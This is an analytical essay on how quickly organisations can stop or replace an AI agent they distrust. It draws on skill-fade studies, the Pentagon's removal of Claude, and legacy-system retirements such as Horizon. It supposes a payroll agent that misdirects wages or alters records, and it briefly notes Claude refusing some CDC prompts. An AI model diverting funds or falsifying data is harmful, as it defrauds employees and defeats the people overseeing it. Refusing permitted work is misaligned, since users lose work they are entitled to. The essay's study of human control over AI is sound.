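Staff can lose access in a day, when someone cancels the licence for the old payroll program or removes the clerks' right to edit pay records. Staff numbers usually fall over months as people leave, though layoffs are quicker, and Canada's government cut its payroll advisers before it had confirmed that its Phoenix system could do their work. Skill probably fades more slowly, but the loss is harder to notice, because a clerk who has forgotten how to calculate back pay seems as competent as ever until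 the agent stops.

### How many people it takes

Suppose a company receives 10,000 customer contacts a day. Its agent handles 6,000 of them and 80 staff handle the other 4,000, or 50 each. Without the agent, the company needs another 120 people. If it moves 30 from other work, they can handle 1,500 contacts a day, leaving 4,500 unanswered. If the company needs 30 working days to hire the other 90 people and they all start at the end of that period, 135,000 contacts go unanswered. If three new people start work each day instead, the total is about 70,000.

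Suppose that each unanswered contact costs the company $5 and that a misbehaving agent does $50,000 of harm a day. If all the new hires start at the end of the hiring period, stopping the agent at once costs $675,000. Leaving it running until then would cost $1.5 million if it is misbehaving, so stopping at once is the better choice only if the probability of misbehaviour is above 45%.

| Who covers the agent's work | Unanswered per day | Unanswered over 30 days | Threshold |
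|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people at full speed | 4,500 | 135,000 | 45% |
| The same 30, and the other 80 staff work a quarter longer | 3,500 | 105,000 | 35% |
| 30 people who are out of practice and half as fast | 5,250 | 157,500 | 52.5% |
| 30 people who cannot open customers' records | 6,000 | 180,000 | 60% |

Each extra person the company can move lowers the threshold by half a percentage point. Hiring twice as fast would halve the loss, but it wouldn't change the threshold, and neither would a faster replacement.

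### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Two companies that replaced customer service staff with AI later wanted people back. One was Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which said in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents (Fortune, 2024). Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* describes those agents as contractors and puts the saving at about $40 million a year. Klarna also stopped hiring for a year. By May 2025 it was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person (Fortune, 2025). Its chief executive admitted that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality".

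Klarna added people but kept the chatbot. According to The Independent, it began with a pilot scheme for remote workers, who would eventually replace the "few thousand" human agents it still used through outside firms. Some of the new workers would therefore take over from other people, not from the AI. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* adds that the company still expected its workforce to shrink as staff left.

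Those outsourced agents may have been a better fallback than the headlines suggested. If there were 3,000 of them, they could have covered the chatbot's work by each doing about 23% more, which might be possible for a few weeks. Keeping the 700 contractors in reserve as well would have cost Klarna roughly the $40 million it saved. Keeping 70 would have cost $4 million a year and covered a tenth of the chatbot's work.

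Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed its mind much sooner. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new voice bot, which it expected to reduce calls by 2,000 a week. Calls rose instead, and managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. In August the bank reversed the cuts and told Information Age that its assessment had been wrong. It let affected staff choose whether to stay or take voluntary redundancy, according to The Market Online.

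The bank was able to act within a month because it could still offer the same people their jobs. A year later, many would have found other work. The bank apologised for the job cuts but did not announce that it was withdrawing the voice bot, so it too appears to have kept the AI and added people. Neither company had to cover all of the AI's work at once, as a company would after cutting off an agent it distrusted.

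### How quickly skill fades

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics, some in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

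This may not be a loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections: the patients differed between the two periods, the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients before they used AI and in 30.0% after they stopped using it. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

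Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore wear off once the AI is gone. If so, a company would get its worst work in the first days after cutting off an agent, while staff were also dealing with the agent's unfinished work. But doctors in both countries still performed the whole procedure themselves, and the AI only pointed things out, so the results cannot show what happens to people who hand over an entire process for years.

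People who join after an agent has taken over may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library of ready-made code. Half had access to an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had access to the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on finding and explaining errors, which someone taking over from a faulty agent would have to do.

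Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. In the three where people tried to understand the code, for instance by asking for explanations, average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three they ranged from 24% to 39%. The groups were small and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more capable ones may simply have asked better questions. The experiment measured how well people learned something new in about half an hour, so it cannot show how fast an experienced payroll clerk forgets.

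Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how people perform soon after losing an assistant. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. Those who had used AI did worse without it and were more likely to give up. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, an experiment from August 2026, found no such harm, and less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better afterwards. However, it tested people on the problem they had just worked on, so they may have been repeating what the assistant had told them.

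In a small South Korean study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten heavy users of language models gave them up for four working days. Some accepted poorer writing, and some dropped tasks or put them off until the study ended. One participant, a junior programmer, called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Six of the ten were students, and all ten knew they would soon have the AI back. After a permanent cutoff, workers could not put tasks off until the AI returned, and some office work, such as payroll, has deadlines that cannot be moved.

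### An accounting firm that took a process back

The closest case to people taking back a whole process involves older software that followed fixed rules. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years, a program had calculated how much value the buildings, vehicles and machines of the firm's clients lost each year, and had prepared the tax reports. In 2015 managers wanted the whole firm to use one system, so they replaced the program with a general accounting system that could not do this work. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

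The accountants found they no longer knew how to do the work. The employee responsible for keeping their knowledge up to date disliked the decision and soon left. The rest did not realise that the program had also been adjusting for differences between the accounts and the tax figures, so nobody made the adjustments. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. The firm had to bring in consultants from the program's maker to trace the errors. It also made training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals, and by mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving.

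Old records were essential to this recovery. The accountants could still open past clients' files in an offline version of the program, and they copied its forms into spreadsheets to work out how it had reached its figures. A company that rents an agent might lose such records when it closes the account, or have to wait for them as UKG's customers did. If the company suspects the agent of altering data, its recent records may also be wrong, and the clerks would need a copy made before the alterations began. Exporting each pay run, with its calculations, to a file that ordinary software can open would solve much of this problem cheaply. Spreadsheets are a crude fallback, but people usually have them, and Pentagon staff went back to them after losing an AI model.

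The firm's managers switched the program off without hesitation because they did not know how much the accountants relied on it. The accountants could not warn them properly either. In an earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) report that staff struggled to say which features the new system needed, because they did not know everything the old one did. This complicates the pessimists' argument. Lost skill makes stopping an agent more disruptive, but it makes an owner reluctant only if the owner knows about it. An owner who doesn't know may stop an agent too readily, on weak evidence, and discover the disruption months later.

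The study covered only one firm, so it cannot show how common this is, and the researchers interviewed only a few people who had done the work under both systems. The firm also chose when to make the change and had no reason to distrust the old program. A company that suddenly had to cut off a suspect agent would have less time and fewer records it could trust.

### Why rare takeovers go badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about supervising industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The person's skill fades from lack of use, yet failures usually demand more skill than normal operation because the situation is unusual. Watching the machine is poor practice, because people cannot keep their attention for much more than half an hour on something that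 hardly ever changes.

Someone who takes over also has to know what state the process is in. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand arrived before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A person who takes over during an emergency has no time for that. Clerks who took over a half-finished pay run with suspect bank details would face a harder job than any they did before the company had an agent.

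A more reliable agent makes this worse, because people get fewer chances to practise. If the payroll agent fails once every two years, the clerks take over for only one payday in 52. Bainbridge concluded that the systems that least often need a person may need the most spending on training. Running the payroll by hand once a quarter would give the clerks eight practice runs in those two years. A manual run cost $15,000 in overtime in the earlier example, so four a year would cost $60,000, half the price of the standby model.

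Practice also preserves the manager's chance to act early. Her 2.5% threshold on the Monday before payday assumed that her clerks could prepare a pay run in four working days. If they have lost the skill and need eight, starting on Monday is too late to finish by Friday, so her threshold that day is already 25%.

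## Whether another model can take the agent's place

If the clerks cannot prepare Friday's payroll by hand, the manager could keep the agent's software and replace only the language model inside it. An engineer can make that change in minutes, but the agent may then pay some of the 3,000 people incorrectly, especially if much of the surrounding software and instructions suits only the old model.

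### What depends on a particular model

Each time the payroll agent does a job, ordinary software sends the model a prompt with written instructions and the data for the job, along with a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with text or a request to use a tool, for instance to change a pay record. The software carries out the request and sends back the result, and this repeats until the job is finished.

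In a hard-coded integration, engineers write one developer's web address, message format and error codes directly into the company's software. Another developer's model may format its requests differently, in which case a payroll system, for example, cannot read them. Gartner recommends putting a layer of software between the agent and the model to translate between formats, so that the company can switch models by changing a setting.

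Translation cannot make the new model behave like the old one. Whoever wrote the prompts adjusted them by trial and error until the old model got the answers right. In payroll, for example, the old model may have treated an empty overtime box as zero, while the new one treats it as missing information and holds back the employee's pay. Someone has to notice the difference and add a sentence to the prompt. If the company also trained the old model on its own records, it has to repeat the training with the new one.

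The company can find such differences by testing. Suppose the new model recalculates last payday's 3,000 payslips and gets every one right. If its error rate were 0.1%, it would have only about a 5% chance of a perfect run, so the true rate is probably lower, or fewer than three wrong payslips each payday. An engineer could run this test in an evening. The test is much weaker for rare cases. If only two of the 3,000 employees were on parental leave, it shows very little about how the model handles that leave. Some of the company's older tests may also need rewriting, because a test that checks for the old model's exact wording will reject a correct answer phrased differently.

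Staff may have saved their own automated workflows with prompts that suit the old model, and often nobody has a full list of them. People who have worked with a model for months also know which of its answers need a second look. After a switch, they may keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new model makes different ones, as Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* points out.

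In this table, the times for the model itself and for military approval come from the Pentagon case described below. The other times are rough guesses for a business like the payroll manager's.

| Part | What a change of model requires | Possible time |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Install it or change a setting | Minutes |
| Tool connections | Change a setting, or rewrite a hard-coded integration | Minutes to weeks |
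| Tests | Run them again and rewrite those tied to the old model's wording | Hours to weeks |
| Prompts | Find out where the new model reads them differently | Days to weeks |
| Saved workflows | Find each one, then check or rebuild it | Weeks to months |
| Users' habits | Learn the new model's typical mistakes | Weeks to months |
| Security approval | Review the new model before it handles sensitive data | 12 to 18 months, by one military estimate |

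A replacement that is worse than the old model can still change the manager's decision. Suppose her engineers can get a new model calculating wages by Thursday night for $20,000 in overtime, but it gets 60 payslips wrong, which cost $100 each to correct. Stopping the old model then costs $26,000 instead of $150,000. If the old model could misdirect $600,000, stopping it costs less on average once the chance of that happening exceeds about 4%, rather than 25%. If the engineers need three weeks to rewrite a hard-coded integration, the new model will not be ready for this payday and the threshold stays at 25%.

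### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the best-documented replacement of a model, the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) removed Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2026 after a dispute over limits on their use. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

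Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had gained clearance to support classified work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, because it did not believe Claude was safe for either. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

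On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Using the act would have treated Claude as essential to the military, even though he was also threatening to label its supplier a danger.

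On 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The military, which had built Claude into many of its systems, got six months to phase it out, according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*.

News reports give different dates for the designation because it happened in stages. Hegseth announced it on 27 February, but his formal determination is dated 3 March, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received a notice on 4 March, and the Pentagon announced this the next day. The company did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, according to its appeals court brief (Anthropic, 2026).

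The deadline for removing Claude also moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the department 180 days, until 2 September. She restarted the 180 days on 2 April, making the final deadline 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Her April memo was almost identical to the March one but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Judge Lin had blocked one version of that designation a week earlier, so the extra four weeks probably had more to do with the lawsuit than with any difficulty in removing Claude.

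### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended one designation on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that it was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In Washington, an appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The same court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

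The Pentagon could therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts the whole time. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have secured Claude's place, since Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

The appeals court treated the military's dependence on AI as a reason to let it remove Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On this reasoning, the more an organisation relies on a model, the more it should worry about a supplier that limits how the model is used. A minor precedent came in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US public health agency, the CDC, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But Judge Lin found that Anthropic had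 no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system, so the company could not have switched it off there.

### Keeping Claude through a war

The United States went to war with Iran the day after Trump's order, and the military kept using Claude. The military used it mainly to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and pick out what mattered, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations to other models, as reported in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

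Davies' March memo warned that adversaries could exploit weaknesses in the Pentagon's daily operations, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". Yet it gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. They could apply to keep Claude longer if the work was critical to a mission and "no viable alternative" existed, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

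If Davies' warning was sincere, the Pentagon kept a system it distrusted because it needed the work, as the pessimists predict. Judge Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. They had continued to negotiate a contract with Anthropic immediately after the ban, and by August they were discussing work with its newer model, Mythos. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. A business that keeps using an agent it has called dangerous may have similar trouble convincing a court, or its own staff, that it believes its own warning.

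### Slow-rolling and spreadsheets

Many of the people who had to give up Claude did not want to. In a Reuters investigation carried by Air Force Times, several of the Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors interviewed considered Claude better than its rivals. One contractor complained that xAI's model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change, as one Pentagon technologist put it, because they were still using Claude to build workflows. Developers did not want to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

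Others complied quickly and did the work by hand. An official said staff had gone back to tools such as Microsoft Excel for some of the searches Claude used to handle in large datasets. The official thought the change was wasteful but said that "no one wants to end their career over this".

Some of the delay came from hope that the dispute would be settled. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in case the government and Anthropic reached an agreement before the deadline. Waiting can make sense even when another model could do the work well. If rebuilding a set of workflows costs $200,000 and there is a 40% chance that the government will lift the ban, waiting saves an average of $80,000. Officials' public statements helped sustain such hopes. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the commerce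 secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "We trust Anthropic" on 2 September, and that a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, replied the next day that the company was still a designated risk.

Bureaucracy used up much of the remaining time. Breaking Defense found that the Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. Its research laboratory formally notified contractors on 9 July, 98 days into the 180-day period, although some had heard earlier. The contractors had until 1 August to find every use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them.

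Finding every use of Claude was difficult because software companies often build on one another's products, and a customer may not know which ones contain it. The rules were also unclear. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told Judge Lin's court that the designation it was reviewing did not stop contractors from using Claude under a general licence to write software for the Pentagon. But the Air Force laboratory wanted to know about any Anthropic products in its contractors' systems.

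Some contractors moved faster. Within days of the ban, ten start-ups had stopped using Claude for defence work and begun to replace it, their investor told CNBC, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. These statements fit the continuity planners' view, but companies that want defence contracts have good reason to describe the change as easy. Some may also have used Claude very little.

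### From minutes to eighteen months

Estimates of how long the removal would take varied widely because they covered different parts of the job. A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple and took minutes. But Palantir's Maven Smart System, which provides intelligence analysis and helps select targets, used prompts and workflows that its developers had built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, according to a source in Air Force Times.

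The longest estimate came from Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, who said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The whole removal took less time. Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work on classified systems had moved by 10 September, 195 days after Trump's order (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

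The Pentagon did not have to start every approval from scratch. xAI had won approval for classified use in the same week as the ban, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), and OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks within hours of the ban. The Pentagon also fast-tracked the move, so Saunders may have been right about an ordinary replacement, in which nobody senior is pushing the approvals through. A company with a similar approval process could save months by getting a second model approved before it needs one.

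Michael's 90% figure is hard to interpret because it could refer to systems, users or tasks. If the remaining 10% included the most sensitive work, Claude could still have done much of whatever harm it was capable of.

Michael also said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". He spoke on the record and had access to the facts, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in making the change look easy. According to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), the Pentagon was still testing replacements for classified systems on 8 June, which leaves enough time for his account to be true.

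Moving the work to another model does not fully cut off the old agent. A payroll agent that nobody uses any more can still send money if its bank credentials work.

On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was about five weeks after the original deadline, only days after the final one, and a little over seven months after Trump's order. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news article that relays the BBC report, overstates the delay as about two months and attributes it to Claude being part of several systems.

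Michael told reporters that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But one official said they could use Claude at home to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on the government's systems at work. Differences in model quality probably explain little of that gap, since the official also complained that the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email.

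Michael thought the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", even apart from its dispute with Anthropic, mainly because a single supplier might fall behind its competitors. Having several models also makes it easier to cut one off, provided each job can run on at least two of them. If analysts use ChatGPT for one mission and Grok for another because each suits its mission better, each mission still depends on one supplier. Losing a supplier would then disrupt fewer missions, but those affected might wait just as long for a replacement.

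### How far the case applies to a distrusted agent

The payroll manager suspects that her agent is sending wages to a thief, but Pentagon staff had no such suspicion about Claude. Anthropic said its government customers had given only positive feedback on the model's performance, and the government distrusted the company more than the software. Pentagon staff were slow to give up Claude, which shows that people are reluctant to lose a tool they like. They might have given it up much faster if they had thought it was dangerous, so the delay doesn't show how long they would keep a tool they feared.

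Claude also had less power than many business agents. Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used it more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software and could not launch a weapon. Some developers had built agents with it, but the ones Air Force Times describes searched data. Replacing an agent that sends payments also means revoking its keys and finding out which payments have gone through. But most businesses don't need military security approval for a new model. The payroll manager's company could therefore need more or less time than the Pentagon's seven months.

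Anthropic's cooperation also helped. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. A company could not count on such help if its supplier had gone bankrupt or if its agent might have been made by criminals.

### The warning about Chinese models

In November 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, warned that American businesses were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own computers. According to their report, as described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), if these models became established, removing them would take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

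The prediction rests on a comparison with the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) recall in the report's foreword that another House committee warned about the two companies' network equipment in 2012. Small, rural telephone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a programme of about $5 billion to replace it.

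The comparison with Huawei is weak because replacing a model takes a different amount of time and may be funded differently. Replacing network equipment means manufacturing new hardware and sending crews to install it on towers across the country. A company can download a new model in an afternoon, although it may then need months to rebuild what surrounds it. Congress reimbursed telephone companies for much of the cost of replacing Huawei equipment, but it might not do the same for Airbnb.

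A more useful figure comes from the chairs' own investigation, in which the delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and said it could switch away from most of the others. If all 25 took six months each, one team replacing them in turn would need more than 12 years, while separate teams working at the same time could finish in six months. The estimate is untested, and DoorDash had reasons both to overstate it, to discourage a ban, and to understate it, to look less dependent on China.

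Airbnb might need longer to switch models for some of its work, because it would have to adapt a replacement and test it. It uses customised versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another customised model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The committees examined only Airbnb, DoorDash and the programming company Anysphere in detail, and described the three as "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

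The chairs also argue that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. A company that switched to an American model might pay more for years. But it would also pay more after a planned withdrawal, so the extra expense is not part of the stopping cost and should not make the company slower to stop a model it distrusts.

A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can leave at its own pace, because the developer cannot switch the model off before a replacement is ready. But free models are easy to lose track of. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so an accountant looking through the invoices would not have found the models. If many companies had to find their models before they could start replacing them, removal across the economy could take years.

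## What the retirement of critical legacy systems shows

Removing a system that a business depends on can take years even when nobody objects. The longest records of such removals come from legacy systems, old systems that stay in service because important work depends on them. Organisations have retired these for decades, so researchers can trace a removal from the first complaint to the last user. They cannot yet trace the removal of an AI agent that has run a payroll for ten years.

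### Why managers keep systems they want to replace

Furneaux and Wade (2017), in *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement*, surveyed 112 senior information systems managers. Managers were less inclined to replace a system when they thought doing so would be risky, and they saw more risk when the system was complex or the organisation had invested a lot in it.

The same two researchers had earlier surveyed IT decision makers in the United States and Canada, and the results seem to contradict this. Respondents were keener to replace a system if it lacked capabilities they needed, if support was hard to get, or if it had few technical links to other systems. Past investment made no significant difference, although interviews with managers before the survey had led the researchers to expect one.

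The two results are compatible if past investment matters only because it makes replacement riskier. A manager who has spent $5 million adapting a payroll system may worry a great deal about having to rebuild the adaptations but not care about the $5 million, which is gone either way. An owner deciding whether to stop an agent should make the same distinction. The cost of stopping includes losses while engineers rebuild the agent's connections, but not what the company paid for the agent.

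Both surveys asked managers what they intended, so their answers cannot show which systems the organisations later replaced. A manager who already wanted to keep a system may also have called replacement risky to justify keeping it. A system that lacks useful features is also a much milder problem than one that may be sending wages to a thief.

### How four software companies retired their old products

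Mehrizi, Modol and Nezhad (2019) studied actual retirements in *Intensifying to cease*. They held 49 interviews about four companies that sold office software and had to move from MS-DOS, an early operating system for personal computers, to Windows. The companies began in the 1990s with similar technology, but some took far longer than others to switch.

| Company | Customers on the old system | Old products | Time to retire them |
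|---|---|---|---|
| SmallCo | About 10 | One | 3 years |
| MedCo | About 50 | One | 8 years |
| LargStrict | More than 200 | 10 core products that shared data | 11 years |
| LargLenient | About 700 | 18 products that worked as one | More than 10 years |

SmallCo had so few customers that it could start again with a separate product and re-enter the small amount of old data worth keeping. Even so, convincing its financial officer took more than a year, because the old products worked and customers were still asking for them.

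The other three companies had to improve their old systems before they could retire them. MedCo's customers bought laser printers, which MS-DOS could not operate without extra software. To make the printers work, MedCo's programmers learned more about MS-DOS than they had ever known. LargStrict needed seven years to build its new products, three more than it had expected, partly because those products had to handle all the old data. Every change to the old system required another change to the new one, so the company refused most large requests during the last two years.

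LargLenient had a separate team move data and functions from the old system to the new one. For several years this team was about as large as the one building the new system. It built gateways, programs that passed data from the old products to the new, and made them mostly one-way so that customers could not keep using the old products through the new ones. It also set dates for removing the gateways, because it had realised that a temporary connection could keep the old system in use.

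A company with a suspect agent could copy the one-way connections and the deadlines, but upgrading the agent the way MedCo upgraded its old system would be a mistake. MedCo could safely add printing to MS-DOS, whereas giving a suspect payroll agent a new tool increases the harm it can do. Freezing the agent's permissions and having people do any new work by hand would be safer, even if that is slower.

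The four companies are a poor guide to how quickly an owner could act if it feared its system. None of them thought MS-DOS was dangerous, and the money they earned from supporting it gave them a reason to go slowly. The researchers also interviewed people in 2008 and 2009 about decisions that were often more than ten years old.

### Horizon, the system the Post Office could not leave

The UK's Post Office had a much stronger reason to stop using Horizon, the branch accounting system Fujitsu has supplied since 1999. Faults in the software made it look as though money was missing from branches. Prosecutors wrongly charged more than 900 sub-postmasters, who run the branches, according to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*.

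In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that Horizon's faults had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that its early versions had not been robust. He considered the version then in use much better. But in 2024 the BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon* quoted a serving postmaster who still complained of shortfalls and said "You can't trust it".

The Post Office has tried to leave in three ways. It first planned to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's, but gave up in late 2022 after finding the work too difficult, at a cost of £31 million. It was also building its own replacement, New Branch IT, which by early 2024 was handling basic mail transactions in two branches. Its budget had grown from £180 million to £1.1 billion by the time government reviewers later rated the project "currently unachievable", according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office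 project to replace Horizon be rescued*. After announcing a new business plan in November 2024, the Post Office dropped New Branch IT and decided to buy software from outside suppliers. The purchase is worth £492 million, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

Each failure meant paying Fujitsu for longer. Extensions agreed in 2021 and 2023 cost £95.6 million and kept Horizon going until spring 2025. Another year cost £63 million, including £21 million to upgrade ageing parts, according to the Post Office's procurement notice *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025). In November 2025, a second notice with the same title announced a further year, to March 2027, for £41 million, bringing the cost of extensions since 2021 to almost £200 million. The contract's total value has reached £2.479 billion, nearly three times the original £847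 million.

In the notices, the Post Office explained why it could not change supplier. Horizon combines five systems, for banking, retail, mail, government services and financial services, and is written in outdated versions of programming languages. A sudden change would disrupt branches, and the Post Office would have to move large amounts of data and pay two suppliers at once. It had a legal reason to stress these difficulties, because procurement rules allowed it to extend the contract without competition only if changing supplier was impractical. It argued that it could not "simply hand this system over to another supplier", but it now plans to hand the system over, so the obstacle was the deadline.

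As each contract neared its end, the Post Office could hardly avoid extending it. The network has 11,500 branches and handles 9 million customer sessions a week, according to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Services*, so the latest extension costs about 9p a session. Closing the counters would have cost far more. A business that considers leaving only when its contract runs out will find every year that it has to stay, because building an alternative takes several years.

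In 2026 the Post Office signed a contract with Accenture, a consulting firm, to take over running Horizon from Fujitsu. It also hired two software companies, OneView Commerce and Escher, to help build the replacement. The new tills will arrive in phases, but the Post Office was still working out the timetable, according to its *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. Later in the year the Post Office agreed to complete the handover from Fujitsu in summer 2027, so it will need Fujitsu for at least a few months beyond the current extension. Fujitsu will then leave more than seven years after the court ruling, and branches will still be using Horizon.

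Horizon stayed in use despite being distrusted because too much depended on it, which supports the pessimists' case. However, the worst harm came from treating its figures as proof of theft, which people could stop doing without turning it off. The postmaster who complained to the BBC also said that, since the court case, the Post Office had been more likely to settle large disputes in the sub-postmaster's favour. Under the contract extension that began in April 2025, Fujitsu no longer has to support prosecutions. These changes reduced the harm from each error but did not make the accounts correct.

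Horizon also shows why it is a mistake to compare an immediate stop with a withdrawal that exists only as a plan. In the running example, the owner with a 20% suspicion was right to prefer a 14-day withdrawal, with an expected loss of $1.4 million, to an immediate stop costing $2 million. If the withdrawal takes 70 days, the expected loss rises to $7 million. If most of the $2 million is a one-off expense, the owner should then have stopped the agent on the first day. Owners should therefore base their estimate of how long a withdrawal will take on previous projects, including the late ones.

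### Phoenix, the payroll that nobody could switch off

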